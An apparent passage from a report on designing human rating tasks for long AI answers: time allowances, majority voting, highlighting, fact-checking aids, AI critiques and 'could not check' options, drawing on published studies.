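An employer who can't run that experiment can base the time limit on how long people take without one. This is a better starting point than most of the allowances described earlier, which were the same for every pair, however long the answers were and however hard their claims were to check. Employers can also change the task so that a useful check takes less time, which may matter more if raters finish early anyway.

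### Setting an allowance from a pilot

The procedure below is based on reasoning. Researchers have used some of its steps separately, but no published study seems to have tested the whole procedure on long AI answers.

1. Pay raters by the hour to judge a sample of pairs with no time limit, and plant an error in some of the pairs.
2. Sort the pairs into groups by word count and by the type of check they need.
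3. Set each group's allowance at the time within which nine out of ten careful raters finished.
4. Once the real work starts, look for submissions bunched just before the limit, and raise the allowance for any group that has them.

An untimed pilot records how long people choose to take, which may be less than they need to check an answer, so the pilot includes planted errors. An allowance based on the lawyers who used about two of their 20 minutes would have been very short. Raters in the pilot should know which claims they have to check, and the employer should count only the times of those who caught the planted errors.

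These are invented results for five groups, with each allowance rounded up to the next five minutes:

| Words in both answers | Type of check | Median time | Nine in ten finished within | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Look up names, dates and figures | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 501–1,500 | Look up names, dates and figures | 15 minutes | 28 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 501–1,500 | Compare sources, as for a drug dose | 22 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
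| 501–1,500 | Follow a proof or test a program | 26 minutes | 58 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1,501–4,000 | Look up names, dates and figures | 34 minutes | 66 minutes | 70 minutes |

The grapefruit pair falls in the third row. Its 45-minute allowance is shorter than the 54 minutes needed to check every claim, because pilot raters skip claims that don't affect the choice. A flat limit of 30 minutes would give the first group twice the time it needs and cut off more than half the raters in the last group. A long allowance needn't cost much if the employer pays for time spent, since half the pairs in the third group would take 22 minutes or less.

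### Why the average is a poor guide

In the pilot for *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022), online workers had 45 minutes for a search task, a quiz and a survey. They took about 30 minutes on average, but some complained of feeling rushed, and the researchers raised the limit to an hour. An average doesn't show how long the slowest workers need, and people who don't know how long a task will take may hurry from the start.

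*Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests how well AI systems complete freelance projects such as web games and logo designs, gave evaluators slightly more time relative to the average time they took. They had up to 20 minutes to judge whether a client would accept one system's work, and took 11.4 on average. They had up to 30 minutes to compare the work of two systems, and took 17.4 on average. The researchers chose both limits after preliminary testing and considered them ample for most evaluations. Each limit is about 1.7 times the average, compared with 1.5 times for the limit that felt rushed. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, and the right multiple depends on how widely times vary.

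*Remote Labor Index* expects evaluators to agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and suggests using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. So a pilot goes out of date when the AI system changes, and the employer has to repeat it.

A pilot also needs enough timings in each group to show the slow end of the distribution. If nine in ten raters finish within a certain time, the chance that all $n$ timings fall below it is $0.9^n$, which is 53% with six timings and 4% with 30. Thirty timings in each of the five groups would take more than 50 hours and cost about $800 at $15 an hour.

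### Scaling by length and sorting by difficulty

A simpler method is to make the allowance proportional to length. The team behind *CLAD* (2017), a dataset of videos that online workers annotated, timed six volunteers on a clip of 1,000 frames and settled on 15 minutes. A video of $f$ frames then got

$$T = \frac{15f}{1000} \text{ minutes}$$

The maximum payment, $3 for 1,000 frames, also scaled with video length. Setting allowances this way takes one small pilot, but it adds no time for work that doesn't depend on length. A 100-frame clip gets 90 seconds, including the time a worker needs to work out what to do. Two videos of the same length also get the same allowance, even when one is much harder.

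Pang and colleagues sorted reading questions by testing their difficulty, whereas sorting usually relies on someone's guess about how hard a check will be. Five workers each had 45 seconds to answer a question, and it went into the "hard" subset only if fewer than three got it right. At their published rates, this cost about $1.60 per question.

An employer could do the same with pairs of answers, but only those with a gold label, and the rule would have to be stricter. Five people guessing at random get at least three correct answers about 10% of the time on a question with four options, but half the time on a choice between two answers. Requiring all five to be right would reduce that to about 3%.

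### Watching for a limit that is too short

If the pilot was a good guide, about one in ten raters should reach the time limit. If a quarter of one group's submissions arrive in the last minute instead, those raters probably needed more time, although raters paid by the hour might also delay submitting.

A lack of bunching near the time limit is weaker evidence, because people who know they have ten minutes may skip checks from the beginning and finish in eight. A better test is to give a random tenth of raters twice the allowance and compare their accuracy with the other raters' accuracy on pairs with gold labels.

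The timer should also cover only the part of the task that needs a limit. Lim and colleagues limited how long people could see each photograph but not how long they took to submit an answer, so that slow typing wouldn't count against them. For long answers, the clock could stop while raters write their justifications.

### Why more raters can't replace more time

Employers often collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. If five raters judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

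$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

When a surface cue leads most raters to the wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If raters given three minutes choose the polished grapefruit answer 55% of the time, a majority of 25 is more likely to choose it than a single rater is.

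Adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate even when the average rater is right more than half the time. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on half the pairs of answers and 40% of the time on the other half, where the better-looking answer is wrong. A single rater is right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 63% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority's accuracy falls to 58%. With a very large number it approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

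In practice, raters do make some of the same errors. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked 475 online participants to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Each of the 1,918 sentences received about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right on 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%). If errors were independent, a majority of five raters with that individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time.

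Five raters with three minutes each cost the same as one rater with 15 minutes. On the grapefruit pair, the single rater has time to read both answers and look up simvastatin, whereas five hurried raters may all vote for the same answer because of its table and bold summary.

### Marking the passages that are wrong

Researchers can also get more information from each rater by asking for more than a choice between answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight the passages they liked and disliked in pairs of long answers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and a small version of Llama 3.1 wrote the answers.

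Three annotators first marked 100 answers and explained their marks in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into checkboxes, 20 for liking a passage and 19 for disliking it. Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked reasons and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

The full task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, even though it involved about ten highlights and 40 ticked boxes. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that recording reasons adds little time because a plain choice already requires people to read carefully and weigh their reasons. They excluded unusually long times, which they attributed to breaks and distractions.

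To use the marks for training, the researchers had the same Llama model rewrite one disliked passage at a time, from the start of the answer to the end. Each version and the one before it form a training pair, with the newer version as the preferred one. One comparison yields 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, or a pair for every 44 seconds of a person's time. They warn against simply counting pairs, since some may be more useful for training than others.

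Four people then compared answers from the trained models on 40 new prompts. The researchers converted the 263 comparisons into Elo scores, a scale on which a model rated $d$ points above another has a $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ chance of beating it.

| What the model trained on | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 |
| First rewrite only | 1525 |
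| Original answer against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Every step of the rewrite, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best model should beat the one trained on plain choices 73% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 81%. The larger number of pairs had almost no measurable effect, since cutting 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered performance by only 14 points. The improvement came from having rewritten answers to learn from. Rewriting everything a person disliked at once worked nearly as well as rewriting it step by step.

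None of this measured whether annotators caught more false claims. The highlighted text alone came to about 830 words per pair, which takes three and a half minutes to read. That leaves four minutes to look at the source document, mark passages and choose an answer. The instructions told annotators to skim the source briefly, and a factual error was only one of the 19 reasons for disliking a passage.

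The method can also fail unnoticed. If an annotator overlooks the simvastatin sentence, the rewrite may keep it, and training then treats an answer containing that sentence as the better one. Agreement between annotators on which passages to mark was negligible, although the researchers point out that someone who leaves a passage unmarked may still agree with another person's mark. Their checkboxes suit answers based on documents, and they doubt that highlighting would work for computer code.

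### A separate pass for accuracy

Marking a passage still leaves one person to judge accuracy and everything else at once, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a good overall impression makes people miss errors. An employer can instead have one group check each answer for accuracy with a search engine and another judge how useful and clear it is. The employer then combines the results using a rule, for example that an answer with a dangerous false claim can't win. The drawback is that two groups have to read the same text.

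*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a partly automatic version from Skywork AI. For pairs where one answer was objectively better, AI models first labelled each answer separately as correct or incorrect. Annotators still read the answers and made the final choice. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a program run for coding questions, and could not leave the decision to an AI model.

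To see what this added, the researchers had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs, each under different conditions. They trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on several standard tests.

| How annotators worked | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
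| Plus search engines, AI tools and the full instructions | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any relabelling, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labels may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is much too large to be noise. But the experiment changed tools and instructions together, and it didn't give annotators more time without tools, so it can't separate the value of tools from the value of time.

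Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. A typical adult can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, so annotators must have relied heavily on the automatic verdicts for long pairs. If the AI judge and the AI answer make the same mistake about simvastatin, the pre-check will approve the error and make the annotator less likely to check it.

### Checking one claim at a time

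In a stricter accuracy pass, raters judge each claim or sentence of the answer separately. This removes the temptation to judge by layout, because a single sentence has no headings or table around it, but it is slow. Jain and colleagues' unaided participants got through 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, the grapefruit pair would take two hours, assuming 20 words a sentence.

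Extra raters are useful if they check different claims. If five people each read both grapefruit answers and check a different ten of the 50 claims, each needs about 14 minutes, and together they check all 50. If they each check the claims that stand out to them, they may all pick the same ten and leave the other 40 unchecked.

People can also leave the easy sentences to an AI system. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used how often the runs agreed as a measure of its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

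Using human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. When participants also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. At the speeds in the study, rating every sentence once would take 76 hours, and rating only the 280 once with that evidence would take 19 hours.

Based on the published percentages, this saving would leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would see. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so a new set would probably show a smaller gain.

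Checking claims one by one does not catch omissions. Every sentence in an answer can be true even if the answer leaves out the warning about simvastatin, so someone still has to compare the whole answer with the question.

### Supplying sources or explanations

People spend much of their time on each claim finding a source, so an employer can put the source beside the answer. The employer can also show a language model's explanation of whether the claim is true, which is faster to read than the source. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared sources with explanations using 80 online participants, 16 in each of five conditions. Each participant judged 20 claims about topics in Wikipedia, with no time limit. People had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were false.

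Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. With ten Wikipedia passages, they were right 73% of the time and took 2.53 minutes per claim. With a ChatGPT explanation, they were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes per claim. A rater with 10.8 minutes left after reading the grapefruit pair could therefore check ten claims with explanations, but only four with passages.

The explanations were wrong for 22% of the claims, and participants did worse on those claims than they would have with no help. Two years later, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with their own fact-checker, on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Their unaided participants could search the web.

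| Study | What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
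| Jain and colleagues | The same, plus AI reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

By Si and colleagues' figures, explanations lead to more accurate labels than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, explanations are faster but produce worse labels. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed when to slow down. Some wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

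Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but it didn't make them more accurate than showing passages did. Showing passages and an explanation together was no better than showing passages alone.

Passages also take time to read. Ten of them came to about 1,900 words, or roughly eight minutes of reading, so participants who took two and a half minutes must have skimmed. The search found all the evidence needed for 81.5% of claims and none of it for 7%. Jain and colleagues found that every kind of AI help slowed people down, and a bare list of search results slowed them most. Evidence was the only kind that clearly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

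Even that benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences. Reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Many of these participants had done similar tasks before, so an employer with experienced raters can't assume that a tool tested on newcomers will help.

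### Written critiques

A critique lists possible faults in an answer, and the rater decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults than people who worked alone.

Assisted people reported about as many faults taken straight from the critiques as unaided people found in total, and about half that many that they found themselves. They may have looked less hard, or the AI may already have listed what they would have noticed. Either way, a fault that the critique misses is probably less likely to be found.

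McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs that other contractors had planted than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, did.

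McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time would do little to help a contractor who doesn't know the library.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and passed on fewer invented ones. But they often kept its comments unchanged and less often added their own. Raters also need time to investigate each false alarm before rejecting it.

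### Shorter answers

The easiest way to help raters check an answer within the time allowed is to give them less text to read and check. An employer can ask the AI system to keep to a word limit, or divide a long report into sections and have raters compare the sections.

Limiting answers to 250 words changes what the labels measure, because raters never judge whether a 2,000-word report is well organised or contradicts itself. The limit can also lead a system to drop qualifications. For example, "statins and grapefruit juice don't mix" is quicker to check than a list of the affected drugs, but it is wrong for someone taking pravastatin.

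Another option is to keep the answers long and show raters where the two answers disagree. Liu and colleagues thought that having AI models label the differences between two answers might be more valuable than the method they used, but found it too expensive for millions of pairs. For the grapefruit pair, the labels would point a rater to simvastatin, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake that both answers share.

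### Letting raters say they could not check

In most labelling tasks, a rater who runs out of time or doesn't know enough still has to pick an answer, and the dataset records the guess as a preference. Some projects let raters decline to choose. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), evaluators comparing AI assessments of research papers' originality had four to seven minutes per example and could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Unclear". "Tie" means the answers are equally good and "Unclear" means the evaluator couldn't tell, so reward model training should treat the two differently.

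People may not use the option to decline when they should. McAleese and colleagues' contractors could decline any example, but declined only 4%, typically because the text wasn't in English or the example was broken. They still reviewed examples they lacked the knowledge to judge. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked participants to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer.

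Pay can encourage raters to choose "could not check" when they are unsure. If a correct choice earns $1, a wrong one nothing and "could not check" 70 cents, a rater earns more on average by admitting uncertainty whenever the chance of being right is below 70%. Wen and colleagues' payments for judging programs instead rewarded confident guesses. If "could not check" pays too much, though, raters can choose it for everything, so the employer has to include some easy pairs with gold labels.

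Someone also has to decide what to do with pairs that raters couldn't check. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide between the answers. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but it also removes the hardest pairs, so the reward model learns mostly from answers that were easy to judge. Sending those pairs to a specialist, or back to the queue with a longer time allowance, keeps them in the data but costs more.
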